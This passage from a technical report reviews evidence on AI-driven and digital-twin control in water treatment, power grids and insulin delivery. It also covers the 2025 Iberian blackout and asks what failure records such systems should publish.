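Estimates of the benefit differ widely. Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a case study from a certification scheme for infrastructure, reports that the plant cut its chemical use by 14 per cent and its power use by 10 per cent. K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* reports savings of more than 4 per cent on chemicals and more than 5 per cent on electricity. The figures may cover different periods, and neither source gives a baseline. Clear water needs less coagulant than muddy water, so chemical use could fall in a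 dry year even if the software had no effect. The case study also lists a carbon reduction rate of 117 per cent, which presumably measures progress towards a target, since a plant cannot cut its emissions by more than 100 per cent.

Much of the financial benefit does not depend on autonomy. Shin puts the savings from K-water's whole programme at about $6.8 million a year, a figure that Blue Dot Network presents as a projection for 43 plants. Of this, $3.15 million comes from cheaper inspections, because vibration sensors alert staff to faults in pumps and motors. Automatic dosing of coagulant and disinfectant accounts for $1.94 million. K-water could therefore keep about 70 per cent of the savings even if an operator had to approve every dose.

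The Korea Institute of Civil Engineering and Building Technology (KICT) announced another Korean system on 22 December 2025, as Asia Business Daily's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals* reports. Every hour, seven AI models predict the best dose of coagulant, and the system checks the prediction in a virtual copy of the plant before applying the result to the real one. In a 12-week trial, chemical use fell by an average of 6.88 per cent compared with previous methods, and the water stayed clear. KICT obtained a performance certificate from a Korean institute that certifies water technology, so this figure has better outside support than those for Hwaseong.

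As a gate, the virtual plant may be vulnerable to the shared-evidence failure that Xia describes. If a dirty sensor makes muddy water look clear and the virtual plant uses the same reading, it will approve too small a dose.

The trial also lasted only 12 weeks, which at one dose an hour is 2,016 decisions. Even if none was harmful, the true rate of harmful doses could be as high as 0.15 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, or about 13 a year. The uncertainty is greater than this, because each hour's dose is usually similar to the last and 12 weeks cannot cover every season. KICT plans further trials with other kinds of raw water.

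Twins have also controlled wastewater treatment, where blowing air into tanks of bacteria uses a lot of electricity. *Real-scale demonstration of digital twins-based aeration control policy optimization* (Heo, Oh and colleagues, 2025) describes a twin that controlled the air supply at a full-scale plant. There, one group of bacteria turns part of the ammonia into nitrite, and another combines the nitrite with the remaining ammonia to make nitrogen gas. The second step needs nitrite and ammonia in the right proportion, which depends on the air supply.

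The twin held the ratio of nitrite to ammonia at its target of 1.1 and cut electricity use by 16.7 per cent while treating about 400 cubic metres a day. The saving, which Heo and colleagues measured themselves, was worth $19,724 a year. That would not pay for much of an engineer's time if the twin needed regular attention.

### Pipe networks

Sensors at each stage of a treatment plant can show the effect of a change before the water goes any further, but the pipes under a city are much harder to observe. For *AI-Driven Framework for Adaptive Water Network Management with Proof-of-Concept Implementation*, Fasha, Al-Maayta and colleagues (2026) simulated a burst pipe in a district of Amman, Jordan. The leak was equal to a fifth of the district's normal demand, yet the pressure at the burst fell by only 3 centimetres of water because two large reservoirs made up the loss. The flow through 15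 nearby pipes did change measurably, but a real utility, unlike the simulation, would need meters on enough of its pipes to detect this.

In a field trial in the Korean city of Daegu, a digital twin has given advice on running the water network but has not controlled it. Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Develops Digital Water Distribution Network Control System* reports that the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) was testing the twin in one district in March 2025. The twin looks for leaks, simulates pressure and chlorine levels, and recommends which valves to close around a leaking pipe. ETRI expects large gains in efficiency, but its announcement contained no measurements.

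The evidence is thin partly because utilities are reluctant to experiment on a network in use. Monsia, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution*, trained neural networks to add chlorine at five points in a simulated water network. They write that nobody can run such experiments on active networks because cities depend on them. That is too strong as a general rule, because K-water runs its software in treatment plants, which cities also depend on. But a plant can check the effect of a new dose before the water leaves the site, whereas chlorine added in the network may reach a customer before anyone tests the water. Fasha and colleagues would require safety validation and regulatory approval before their system took any automatic action on live pipes.

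*WaterAdmin*, by Wen, Tang and colleagues (2026), shows what can go wrong when a learned controller acts. A language model reads descriptions of local events, such as a sports match, and forecasts how much water each area will need. A separate learned controller sets the pumps and valves, because the language model may be too slow or propose something physically impossible. Wen and colleagues tested the system on a simulated network with 97 nodes, where the pressure was supposed to stay between 20 and 100 pounds per square inch (the lower limit is about 14 metres of water).

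| Controller | Pressure above the upper limit | Pressure below the lower limit | Energy, megawatt-hours per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules built into the simulator | 93.49% | 3.09% | 30.01 |
| Learned controller alone | 19.56% | 17.73% | 2.96 |
| Learned controller with forecasts from a language model | 7.57% | 14.95% | 0.85 |

The best version of the learned controller used 97 per cent less energy than the rules, but this overstates its advantage because the rules pumped far too hard. They broke the upper pressure limit 93 per cent of the time, and no utility would run its network that way. The learned controller also broke the lower limit almost five times as often as the rules. Low pressure can leave firefighters short of water and let dirt into leaking pipes. Wen and colleagues penalised such violations during training, so the controller could trade some violations for lower energy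 use and steadier pressure. A gate that blocked any action predicted to breach the lower limit would not allow that trade.

### Old and new automation on the grid

Power grids had automatic control long before digital twins, and most of it is far simpler than a twin. Protective relays disconnect faulty lines. Voltage regulators at power stations respond when the grid's voltage drifts. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) lists automatic generation control among the tools that operators rely on. It adjusts the output of power stations to keep the grid's frequency, and its power exchanges with neighbouring grids, at their scheduled values.

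Cassiadoro and colleagues, who have decades of control-room experience between them, report that operators are hesitant about new automation. Operators want a tool that is accurate, deals with a problem they actually have, and lets them take manual control if it fails.

Simulation results for learned control are much easier to find than records from live grids. One example is topology control, which reroutes power by switching. Tools such as GridOptions already recommend switching plans to operators. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) let software do the switching itself, but on a simulated grid with only 14 substations. When a line comes close to its limit, the software tries sequences of switching actions in a simulator and picks one that keeps the grid running.

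Each test could last up to 8,064 time steps. Without adjustments, the grid survived for an average of 10.5 per cent of that period. With the best version of the software, it survived for 98.43 per cent. This is a strong result for the benchmark, but the average is below 100 per cent, so some tests still ended in a collapse. Software that planned with wrong line ratings, like those Rafy gave TwinGridShield, might do worse.

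Zetto and colleagues also found that the software learned fastest and most reliably when its only input was how heavily each line was loaded. Adding other measurements, including voltages, slowed its learning. Leaving them out may be right for a benchmark in which overloaded lines are the main danger, but a controller without voltage measurements could not have responded to the failure that blacked out Spain and Portugal in 2025.

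### Ninety seconds in Spain

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power. In its briefing on the official inquiry, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the association of European grid operators (ENTSO-E) calls it the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage.

Operators control voltage largely through reactive power, a component of alternating current that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage around it. Spain has large coils called shunt reactors to do this, and its power stations also absorb some reactive power.

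The voltage began to vary significantly at about 10:30, and after noon the flow of power across the grid twice began to swing back and forth. Operators in Spain and France calmed the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but these measures also raised the voltage. The operators had disconnected some of the reactors because the voltage was at times too low during the swings. Reconnecting them required a manual decision and took time. At 12:32, about 58 per cent of the reactor capacity was in use.

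According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts soon after 12:32. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. A plant that absorbed 20 units while producing 100 megawatts would absorb only 10 at 50 megawatts, even if the voltage was already too high. Because the plants absorbed less reactive power as their output fell, the voltage rose further.

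| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, with 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in several regions disconnect, with 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
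| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

Relays automatically disconnected the plants to protect equipment from high voltage, but each plant that disconnected also stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for the rest. Each relay was set up to protect its own site, not the grid as a whole. Some also tripped too early, because their owners had set them to trip at voltages the rules required plants to withstand, or without the short delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

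Automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers when the frequency falls, worked as designed but could not stop the Iberian collapse. It is meant to correct a shortage of generation, and EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) points out that disconnecting customers can make high voltage worse.

Requiring approval for each action could not have helped in the last half-minute. The inquiry's panel recommends automatic control of the shunt reactors because manual switching was too slow. A simple controller, with no digital twin or AI, could connect a reactor when the voltage passed a threshold. It would need a delay or some other safeguard, because the second set of swings took about five seconds each and a controller that responded to every one could have kept switching reactors in and out.

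A twin might have been more useful earlier in the day. Operators made more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning, and EPRI warns that so many can make it hard to keep track of the grid's condition. Grid operators' tools for assessing the risk of a failure typically run every five or ten minutes. The final rise in voltage and the collapse took less than 90 seconds, so a tool on that schedule could have missed them. But in the roughly two hours before, it could have shown that the grid was short of ways to absorb reactive power and recommended starting another power station.

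After a total blackout, operators can restart the grid from a few power stations that can start without outside power. In Spain, several such attempts failed, including those in Galicia and Andalusia, and those regions had to wait for power from their neighbours. Spain's regulator has since warned that nobody had ever fully tested the restoration process (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*). Cassiadoro and colleagues observe that some emergency tasks are so rare that an operator may never perform them in a career. The panel wants realistic restart tests at least every three years.

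### Dividing the responsibility

The inquiry found no single cause. Red Eléctrica, which operates the Spanish grid, relied on manual switching, and its measures to reduce the swings raised the voltage. Several conventional power stations provided less reactive power than they were supposed to, and many plants had the wrong relay settings. The rules also contributed, because they kept wind and solar plants from responding to voltage and set no financial penalty for conventional stations that provided too little reactive power. They also let the main grid run at up to 435 kilovolts for short periods, though some generators could disconnect at that voltage.

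The panel's job was to explain the failure, and it explicitly left liability to national authorities. Its 49 members came from grid operators and regulators across Europe. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists one from Red Eléctrica and three from the Spanish regulator, although experts from two unaffected grid operators led the work. Iberdrola and Endesa, which generate much of Spain's power, paid for a separate review by EPRI, which noted that fewer voltage-controlling power stations were scheduled that day than on any other day in 2025. Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) reports that their trade association made a similar point when it blamed Red Eléctrica. The observation may well be correct, but it shifts attention away from the generators' own settings.

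The energy and competition regulator is the forum with power to impose consequences. In April 2026, CNMC (2026) announced a series of proceedings over suspected rule breaches, some of them on days other than the day of the blackout. It stressed that the proceedings do not in themselves attribute the cause of the blackout to any company. The regulator can therefore punish a power station for a wrong relay setting without proving that the setting caused the blackout. This is a sensible approach when many companies may have contributed to a failure, because the regulator can judge each one against its own duties.

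The penalty process is also slow. By June there were more than 100 case files. Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reports that the regulator expects to close about fifty in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last. By 3 December 2026, more than 19 months after the blackout, the regulator had calculated the first penalties, for minor breaches, and was preparing to send them, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026).

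Irigoyen (2026), in *Spanish energy company Repsol sues Iberdrola, Naturgy and Endesa for 120 million*, reports that the oil company Repsol is seeking €120 million from its three electricity suppliers for losses and damage at its refineries, and has named Red Eléctrica as jointly liable.

These disputes concern fixed settings that an investigator can look up. If the relays had been learned controllers whose behaviour changed over time, each company would also have had to show what its controller would have done that day.

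### Savings without failure rates

The Iberian inquiry published a 472-page account of what went wrong. The table shows that the evidence on AI-driven control is much less complete. "Not given" means the accounts cited above do not include the information.

| System | Who measured the benefit | Compared with | Fallback | Failures published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwaseong plant | Not given; K-water and Blue Dot Network published figures | Not given | Not given | None |
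| KICT dosing trial | KICT, with a certificate from an outside institute | "Previous methods" | Not given | None |
| Wastewater aeration | The researchers | Not given in the abstract | Not given in the abstract | None in the abstract |
| Daegu pipe network | No measured benefit | – | The twin only gives advice | None |
| WaterAdmin | The researchers, in simulation | The simulator's rules and a simpler learned controller | None in the design | Yes, as breaches of the pressure limits |
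| Topology control | The researchers, in simulation | Doing nothing and other learned controllers | None in the tests | Yes, as tests that ended early |

The simulation studies report failure rates, but the accounts of working plants report only savings. None of these sources describes an incident in which AI-driven control harmed anyone or nearly did, and the Iberian inquiry did not list an AI system among the causes it identified. This is weak evidence of safety, because smaller incidents may go unreported. European rules require an expert panel to investigate a blackout on the Iberian scale, but a waterworks might never have to tell anyone outside the company that its software chose a bad dose if an operator corrected it in time.

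K-water could supply much better evidence than any trial so far. Software that recalculates a dose every five minutes makes more than 105,000 decisions a year. The company could publish how many hours the software was in control, how often operators overrode it, how often the plant returned to its fallback, and each time the water left its permitted range. To measure the benefit, a plant with two parallel treatment lines could let the software control one and operators control the other. Both lines would receive the same water on the same day, so a dry year could not account for any difference in savings between them.

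For now, the evidence from treatment plants supports automatic dosing within firm caps if an independent sensor can detect a mistake before the water leaves the site, but not letting a twin control a city's valves. A water company could start by comparing the twin's recommendations with what its operators did and what happened to the pressure. It could then let the twin adjust one pump within a narrow range, with a fixed speed as the fallback.

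On power grids, the case for more autonomy is clearest for simple devices such as automatic reactor switches, because people are too slow and engineers can test the switching rule in advance. Grid companies should also check how the settings of existing devices interact, since the relays in Spain made the collapse worse while protecting their own plants. A learned controller should pass the same checks before it operates a switch. Engineers should test it with high voltage, wrong line ratings and the simultaneous loss of several power stations, as well as the overloaded lines it was trained on.

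## What automated and twin-guided treatment has done for patients

Automated insulin delivery has a much fuller public record than AI-driven control of waterworks or power grids. According to the University of Virginia's *CDT Researchers Find the Future of Diabetes Management Isn't Automation* (2026), more than 1.4 million people use glucose sensors and automated insulin delivery. Researchers have compared these systems with ordinary treatment in randomised trials, and regulators publish counts of injuries from faulty sensors. Most other medical twins only advise a doctor or a patient, and far fewer people have used them.

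### One dosing cycle

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood, so they have to take it as a drug. Too much causes low blood sugar, and too little for too long can cause ketoacidosis, in which the blood becomes dangerously acidic. Most automated insulin systems are what *Diabetes and technology* calls hybrid closed loops. A sensor sends glucose readings to an algorithm, which continually adjusts the background flow of insulin from a pump, but the wearer still has to tell the system to deliver a dose for each meal.

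The figures in this example are invented and are not medical guidance. At 8 p.m. the sensor reads 190 milligrams per decilitre, and the wearer is still digesting a meal that should add another 30. An earlier dose has left 1.5 units of insulin active in the body, and each unit lowers this person's glucose by 40. The background flow roughly balances the glucose that the liver releases, so the software leaves both out and forecasts

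190 + 30 − (1.5 × 40) = 160

The target is 120, so the extra dose is

(160 − 120) ÷ 40 = 1 unit

If the software ignored the insulin already active, it would calculate 2.5 units and send the glucose down to 60, which is too low.

Next, a cap limits any automatic dose to, say, 0.6 units. The pump delivers that dose, and five minutes later the cycle repeats with a new reading and 0.6 more units of active insulin to account for.

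At 3 a.m. the wearer's glucose reading is 100 mg/dL and one unit of insulin is still active. The software forecasts a drop to 60 and suspends the background flow of insulin. The active unit will keep lowering glucose, so an alarm also wakes the wearer, who eats some sugar. If the sensor fails altogether, the pump falls back to a fixed background rate, and the wearer tests blood from a fingertip and orders any extra insulin by hand.

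### Steadier glucose and rare emergencies

Trials usually measure time in range, the share of the day that glucose spends between 70 and 180 mg/dL. *Closed-loop therapy* (2025), a review of trials in type 1 diabetes, reports average gains of 7 to 15 percentage points, or about 1.7 to 3.6 hours a day, with no significant increase in time below 70 mg/dL.

*Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* (2026) summarises a trial by Wadwa and colleagues that followed 102 children aged two to five for 13 weeks. Time in range rose from 56.7 to 69.3 per cent with automation, and from 54.9 to 55.9 per cent with standard care. The standard-care group also wore glucose sensors, so better information alone cannot explain the difference.

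The gains are larger in type 2 diabetes, in which the body responds poorly to insulin. Ali, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, pooled ten randomised trials with 786 adults and found a gain of 22 points. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* (2026) describes a trial of a fully automatic system in 26 adults who needed dialysis. Their time in range was 52.8 per cent with the system and 37.7 per cent with conventional treatment, so even with the system they were out of range for almost half the day.

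The evidence on severe lows, in which a person typically needs someone else's help, is much less conclusive. Seven trials of Control-IQ, a widely used algorithm, showed a gain of almost 12 percentage points in time in range but no significant change in daytime lows of any severity, according to *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* (2025). *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents* (2025) pooled four trials with 508 young participants. The rate of severe lows was 1.7 times as high with automation, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.63 to 4.60, so the results are compatible with anything from about a third fewer severe lows to more than four times as many.

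Trials rarely show whether automation reduces severe lows, because these are uncommon. Suppose two people in 100 have one each year under ordinary treatment, and automation halves that rate. By a standard calculation, a trial would need to record about 65 severe lows to have a good chance of detecting the improvement, which means following more than 4,000 people for a year.

Ketoacidosis is also rare, but the evidence suggests an increase with automated treatment. Six of the trials in children and adolescents recorded eight cases among 519 participants, seven of them in the automated groups. *Hybrid closed-loop insulin therapy and risk of severe hypoglycaemia and diabetic ketoacidosis* (2025), by Karges, Rosenbauer and colleagues, is a much larger observational study of people aged 2 to 20. It also found more ketoacidosis with automation, but fewer comas from low glucose and no significant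 change in severe lows. Public and professional bodies funded the study, not a pump maker. However, doctors and families chose who used automation, so the groups may have differed from the start.

### Which link failed

Most of the documented failures came from the sensor, the pump or the wearer, all of which the dosing algorithm depends on. The table's sensor figures come from recalls of Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 range. Its other figures come from *Real-World Clinical Impact of Using Personal Glucose Targets*, which covers more than 8,600 users of the automated system CamAPS FX over more than 500,000 days in total. Those users reported 11 severe glucose lows and 13 cases of ketoacidosis.

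| Link | What went wrong | Recorded harm |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Readings below the true glucose level | 860 serious injuries and 7 deaths by 7 January 2026 |
| Sensor | Readings above the true glucose level | 2 injuries and no deaths by September 2024 |
| Wearer | Apparently ordered too much insulin by hand | 7 of the 11 severe lows |
| Infusion set (the tube and the part under the skin) | Failed | 4 of the 13 ketoacidosis cases |
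| Automation | Was not running | 6 of the 13 ketoacidosis cases |

The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* reports the 860 injuries, and the American Hospital Association's *FDA issues most serious recall for certain glucose monitor sensors* (2026) notes that the recall is Class I, the most serious kind. An earlier FDA alert, reproduced in the Alabama Board of Medical Examiners' *FDA ALERT*, had counted 736 injuries and the same seven deaths by 14 November 2025. Some or all of the additional 124 injuries may predate the alert, because publicity can prompt people to report older ones. HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths* reports that the recall affected about 3 million sensors, and that about 60 of the injuries and none of the deaths occurred in the United States. epocrates' *FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors recalled* (2024) describes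 an earlier recall for the opposite fault.

These counts cover more than automated pumps. The FDA warns that a person who sees a false low may eat too much carbohydrate, or skip or delay insulin. A pump using the same reading would similarly hold back insulin, which protects the wearer during a real low but causes harm when the low is false. A cap would not help, because it limits only how much insulin the pump can give. This is another shared-evidence failure, which a fingertip test can reveal.

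A failed infusion set can also make the forecast wrong, because the software counts insulin that never reached the body. Suppose the 1.5 units in the 8 p.m. example had leaked onto the skin. The glucose would be heading for 220, but the software would still forecast 160 and order 1 unit instead of 2.5. That dose might leak too. The pump holds only short-acting insulin, so the body would soon run short. Karges and colleagues advise monitoring ketones, the acids that build up in ketoacidosis, in the blood or urine when control may be failing, according to the German Center for Diabetes Research. A ketone test can reveal a shortage of insulin even if the sensor and the pump's records both look normal.

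The six cases that occurred while the automation was off show why researchers should also count the hours outside automatic control. In the dialysis trial, the one severe low during the closed-loop period also came when the algorithm was not operating. A system that often returns control to an unprepared patient could look very safe if researchers left those hours out.

### Twins that advise people with diabetes

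An automated insulin pump depends on its settings as well as its sensor readings, and a digital twin can help choose those settings. In *Human-machine co-adaptation to automated insulin delivery*, Kovatchev, Colmegna and colleagues (2025) built a twin of each participant from pump and sensor data sent to the cloud. The software optimised the pump's settings every two weeks. Participants could also replay their own data with different settings, for example to see what the twin predicted would happen with more insulin overnight before they changed the pump.

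Seventy-two people completed the six-month randomised trial. All of them received both the twin and ordinary graphs and statistics, some starting with the twin and others with the graphs. The twin raised time in range from 72 to 77 per cent, a gain of about 70 minutes a day, while the graphs added nothing to automation alone. The trial tested the optimised settings and the replays together, so it does not show whether patients benefited from experimenting or just from better settings. The researchers also come from the university that developed the insulin system, so it would be desirable for an independent group to repeat the trial.

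Twin Health, a Californian company, sells a digital twin for type 2 diabetes that predicts how a patient's glucose will respond to particular foods. An app marks foods green, orange or red and gives advice on exercise and sleep. In a trial led by Cleveland Clinic (2025), 100 patients used the system and 50 received usual care. The goal was to have an HbA1c (a measure of average glucose over about three months) below 6.5 per cent at one year while taking no diabetes drug except metformin. In the twin group, 71 per cent met this goal, compared with 2.4 per cent under usual care.

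That gap exaggerates the difference in glucose control. A patient under usual care whose glucose was excellent on a second drug counted as a failure, although reducing drugs is not normally a goal of such care. Average HbA1c is a fairer comparison, and it still shows a substantial benefit, falling by 1.3 points in the twin group and 0.3 points in the other. Cleveland Clinic's *Randomized Clinical Trial Demonstrates AI-Supported Coaching Program Improved Outcomes* describes how the twin group also had human coaches, with daily chats for the first ten days and video calls through the year. The trial's design therefore cannot show how much the predictions contributed. Twelve patients in the twin group and two in the other group left early.

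The trial took place at a single centre, which the researchers acknowledged as a limitation, according to Patient Care Online (2025). The trial's registration, reproduced in BiotechHunter's *Randomized Controlled Trial of Digital Twin Precision Treatment*, lists Cleveland Clinic as lead sponsor and Twin Health as a collaborator. Licensed clinicians supervised the medication changes, but the clinic's accounts do not include a figure for how often they decided against one.

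Results without a comparison group look even better, but they are harder to attribute to the twin. *One-year outcomes of a digital twin intervention for type 2 diabetes* reports an average fall of 1.8 points in HbA1c among 1,853 people who completed a year in a commercial programme. People often join such a programme when their glucose is unusually high, and some would have improved anyway, as the patients without a twin did in the Cleveland trial.

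### Twins of the heart

In atrial fibrillation, the upper chambers of the heart beat irregularly. Doctors can treat it by ablation, which destroys small areas of heart tissue. The standard procedure isolates the veins that bring blood from the lungs, but the arrhythmia often returns. Doctors can use a digital twin of the patient's heart to simulate the arrhythmia and look for other places to treat.

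Baek, Kwon and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical Outcomes of Computational Virtual Mapping-Guided Catheter Ablation*, built such a twin during the operation. The doctor mapped the heart's electrical activity and sent the map to a modelling team. While the doctor spent 30 to 40 minutes on the standard procedure, the modellers simulated the arrhythmia and marked further targets. Among 170 randomised patients, the arrhythmia came back in 25 per cent of those treated with a twin and 42 per cent of those treated without one. But the researchers had already excluded 52 of the 222 patients they enrolled, because their hearts did not stay out of fibrillation long enough to map. The results do not apply to these patients, who may have been the hardest to treat.

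A larger trial from South Korea compared the standard procedure alone with the standard procedure plus twin-guided ablation in 304 patients. After 18 months, 77.9 per cent of the twin group and 59.5 per cent of the others had no recurrence, according to the European Society of Cardiology's *Digital twin technology helps reduce the recurrence of atrial arrhythmias* (2025). Complications and operating times were similar. Public money paid for the trial, and one of the researchers is the inventor on a patent for the software.

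The twin found extra targets in only 43.2 per cent of its group, and everyone else had the standard procedure. If the extra ablation produced the whole 18.4-point difference, the patients who received it gained about 43 percentage points, which would be a remarkable effect. Part of the difference may be due to chance, and a trial at other hospitals would show whether it persists.

Ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm in the lower chambers, is harder to treat. Johns Hopkins University made twins of ten patients' hearts from magnetic resonance scans, and doctors treated only the places the twins identified. The university's press release, *Digital twin hearts deliver 100% success in arrhythmia trial*, reports a 100 per cent success rate, compared with 60 per cent for ordinary treatment. However, two patients had a brief episode while healing, and epocrates' *Digital twin heart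 shows promising results in arrhythmia ablation* (2026) counts eight of the ten as free of recurrence.

Whether to count episodes during healing matters in such a small trial. If the true success rate were still 60 per cent, ten successes out of ten would happen by chance less than once in 100 trials, but eight or more would happen about once in six. Leaving out these episodes is normal, and the Korean trial ignored the first three months. But the 60 per cent must then come from patients counted the same way, and the Hopkins trial had no control group to ensure this. ScienceAlert (2026) reports that the team hopes to run a larger study with other hospitals. One author works for Johnson & Johnson's medical technology business.

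A randomised trial called inEurHeart has enrolled 112 patients with this arrhythmia. *Enhancing randomized clinical trials with digital twins* cites early reports that planning the procedure on a digital twin shortened it by 60 per cent and raised the rate of immediate success by 15 percentage points. The immediate results are encouraging, but the arrhythmia can return months later.

The accounts of these heart trials do not report how often doctors rejected a twin's target. In Baek and colleagues' trial, the protocol called for treating the marked areas, and at Johns Hopkins the doctors aimed only at the twin's targets. The results therefore show what happens when doctors follow the advice, but provide no evidence that a doctor would notice a bad target. This gap is serious because clinicians readily accept wrong advice in other settings.

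The edges of scarred heart tissue can be hard to locate on a scan, and an error could lead to a bad ablation target. *Accounting for uncertainty in computational models of ventricular tachycardia improves ablation guidance* (2026) describes a method that simulates several plausible versions of the scar and combines the results in a map of targets. A doctor could then see whether a target depended on one doubtful reading of the scan.

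### What past records teach a model

A treatment model can draw wrong conclusions even from accurate records, because doctors do not choose treatments at random. In an invented example, doctors usually give the sickest patients a higher dose of a drug.

| | Survived on the higher dose | Survived on the lower dose |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 48 of 80 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Less ill | 19 of 20 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
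| All patients | 67 of 100 | 82 of 100 |

The higher dose is better for both kinds of patient, but a model that left out severity of illness would estimate that it reduced survival from 82 to 67 per cent. In this case, including severity would solve the problem, which is called confounding, but records often omit what influenced a doctor, such as how breathless a patient looked.

Insulin records have the same flaw. People take extra insulin when their glucose is high or rising, so a model may learn that insulin is followed by high glucose. Ibrahim, Banjar and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting accuracy is not enough*, trained neural networks on the records of 13 people in Manchester and 12 in an American dataset. They then raised the insulin input step by step to see whether the predicted glucose fell. It rose instead, unless training included a rule that pushed the prediction in the right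 direction.

Checking the forecasts against real glucose would not have revealed this. Over one and two hours, every network did worse than assuming that glucose would not change. That assumption gives the same forecast whether a person takes no insulin or ten units, so it is useless for choosing a dose. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore want developers to test a model's response to treatment separately from its accuracy. Their test covers only the direction of the response, so a twin that passed could still predict half the real effect and recommend twice the right dose.

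A prospective randomised trial deals with confounding by assigning treatment at random. If a coin toss had decided the dose in the example, about half of each group would have received the higher one. Survival would then have been about 78 per cent on the higher dose and 70 per cent on the lower. In a trial of a twin, researchers randomly assign some patients to twin-guided care and compare their outcomes with those of the other patients. This tests twin-guided care as a whole, even if nobody fully understands the model. However, the trial measures an average effect, and a twin that helps most patients may still harm an unusual one.

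### Consent, variation and the patient as supervisor

Patients differ from one another far more than two lengths of the same cable do. In the settings recorded for the 13 people in Manchester, one unit of insulin lowered glucose by 14 to 73 milligrams per decilitre, depending on the person. The 1-unit dose in the example would bring one of these people from 160 to 146 and another to 87. Exercise and sleep can also change a person's response, so a correct setting may be wrong a month later.

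A patient can also decline an automated pump without affecting anyone else's treatment, whereas a household cannot opt out of the pressure that a water company sets for its district. Baek and colleagues obtained written consent from every participant before enrolment. Before consenting to a twin that acts, a patient should know what it may change without approval, when it will return control, and what the patient must do then. If the manufacturer later gives the twin more authority, for example by raising the cap on automatic doses, the patient should have the chance to decide again.

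Patients who consent to automated insulin delivery often become its supervisors. Kovatchev, in the University of Virginia's *Digital twin technology* (2025), describes treatment decisions as shared between the algorithm and the wearer. The wearer has a stronger reason to notice a mistake than any control-room operator, and knows about a missed meal or a planned run. But the wearer sleeps for a third of the day and has no colleague to take over. Severe low glucose can also cause confusion or unconsciousness, so the only person who can respond may be unable to when it matters. An alarm that also reaches a relative would help, and parents of a two-year-old have to supervise from the beginning.

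Some arrangements give patients less control than they appear to. *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses* (2025) describes a trial for people who inject insulin, in which an algorithm adjusted the dose settings in an app every week. The app resembles an advisory twin because the patient injects each dose, but few patients could tell whether the new settings were right.

The patient's role in treatment also makes it easy to blame them too soon. Seven of the episodes of severe low blood sugar among CamAPS FX users appeared to follow excessive manual doses. An investigator should still ask whether the pump clearly displayed the active insulin and warned the wearer about the size of the dose. Otherwise the injured patient becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for the failure of a system they had limited control over.

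### Conditions that are harder to measure

Insulin dosing is well suited to automation. A sensor measures glucose every few minutes, insulin is known to lower it, and a dosing mistake usually shows within hours. Patients can correct mildly low glucose with sugar, and they can fall back on manual dosing, which is already familiar. Few other treatments have all these advantages.

Hospitals are a natural next setting for automated insulin delivery, because the glucose measurement and the drug are the same as in home use. *Efficacy and Safety of Open-Source Hybrid Closed-Loop Automated Insulin Delivery* (2026) reports a randomised pilot trial in China among patients having surgery. Patients' glucose was in the target range 76.4 per cent of the time with automation and 61.2 per cent with a conventional pump and sensor. Neither group had an episode of severe low blood glucose, but the trial was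 too small to detect rare emergencies.

Intensive care also produces continuous measurements, but they are less closely tied to the outcome. A drug can raise a patient's blood pressure to its target while the kidneys continue to fail. Several drugs may act at once, and an unconscious patient can't consent to the treatment or supervise it. A loop that adjusts one drug within narrow limits might work with a nurse at the bedside, but the insulin results do not support giving a twin control of all of a patient's sepsis treatment.

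Twin-guided treatment is even further off for cancer. A tumour's response to a drug may become visible only on a scan weeks later, after the patient has already had the drug and its side effects. Doctors cannot repeat those weeks with another treatment, whereas a person with diabetes can compare two overnight settings in the same month. San and colleagues nevertheless count oncology, with cardiology and endocrinology, among the fields where medical twins first appeared, which they attribute to continuous monitoring and individual modelling.

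For cancer and sepsis, a twin should therefore advise clinicians, and a trial should measure how they use its advice. Doctors could write down their own plan before random assignment determines whether they see the twin's. They would then record the treatment they chose and explain any departure from the twin's proposal. Researchers could compare patient outcomes between the two groups and count how often the advice changed a plan. Independent specialists could review the rejected proposals to judge whether they were dangerous or merely unfamiliar.

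## Who answers for harm in law, and what records are needed

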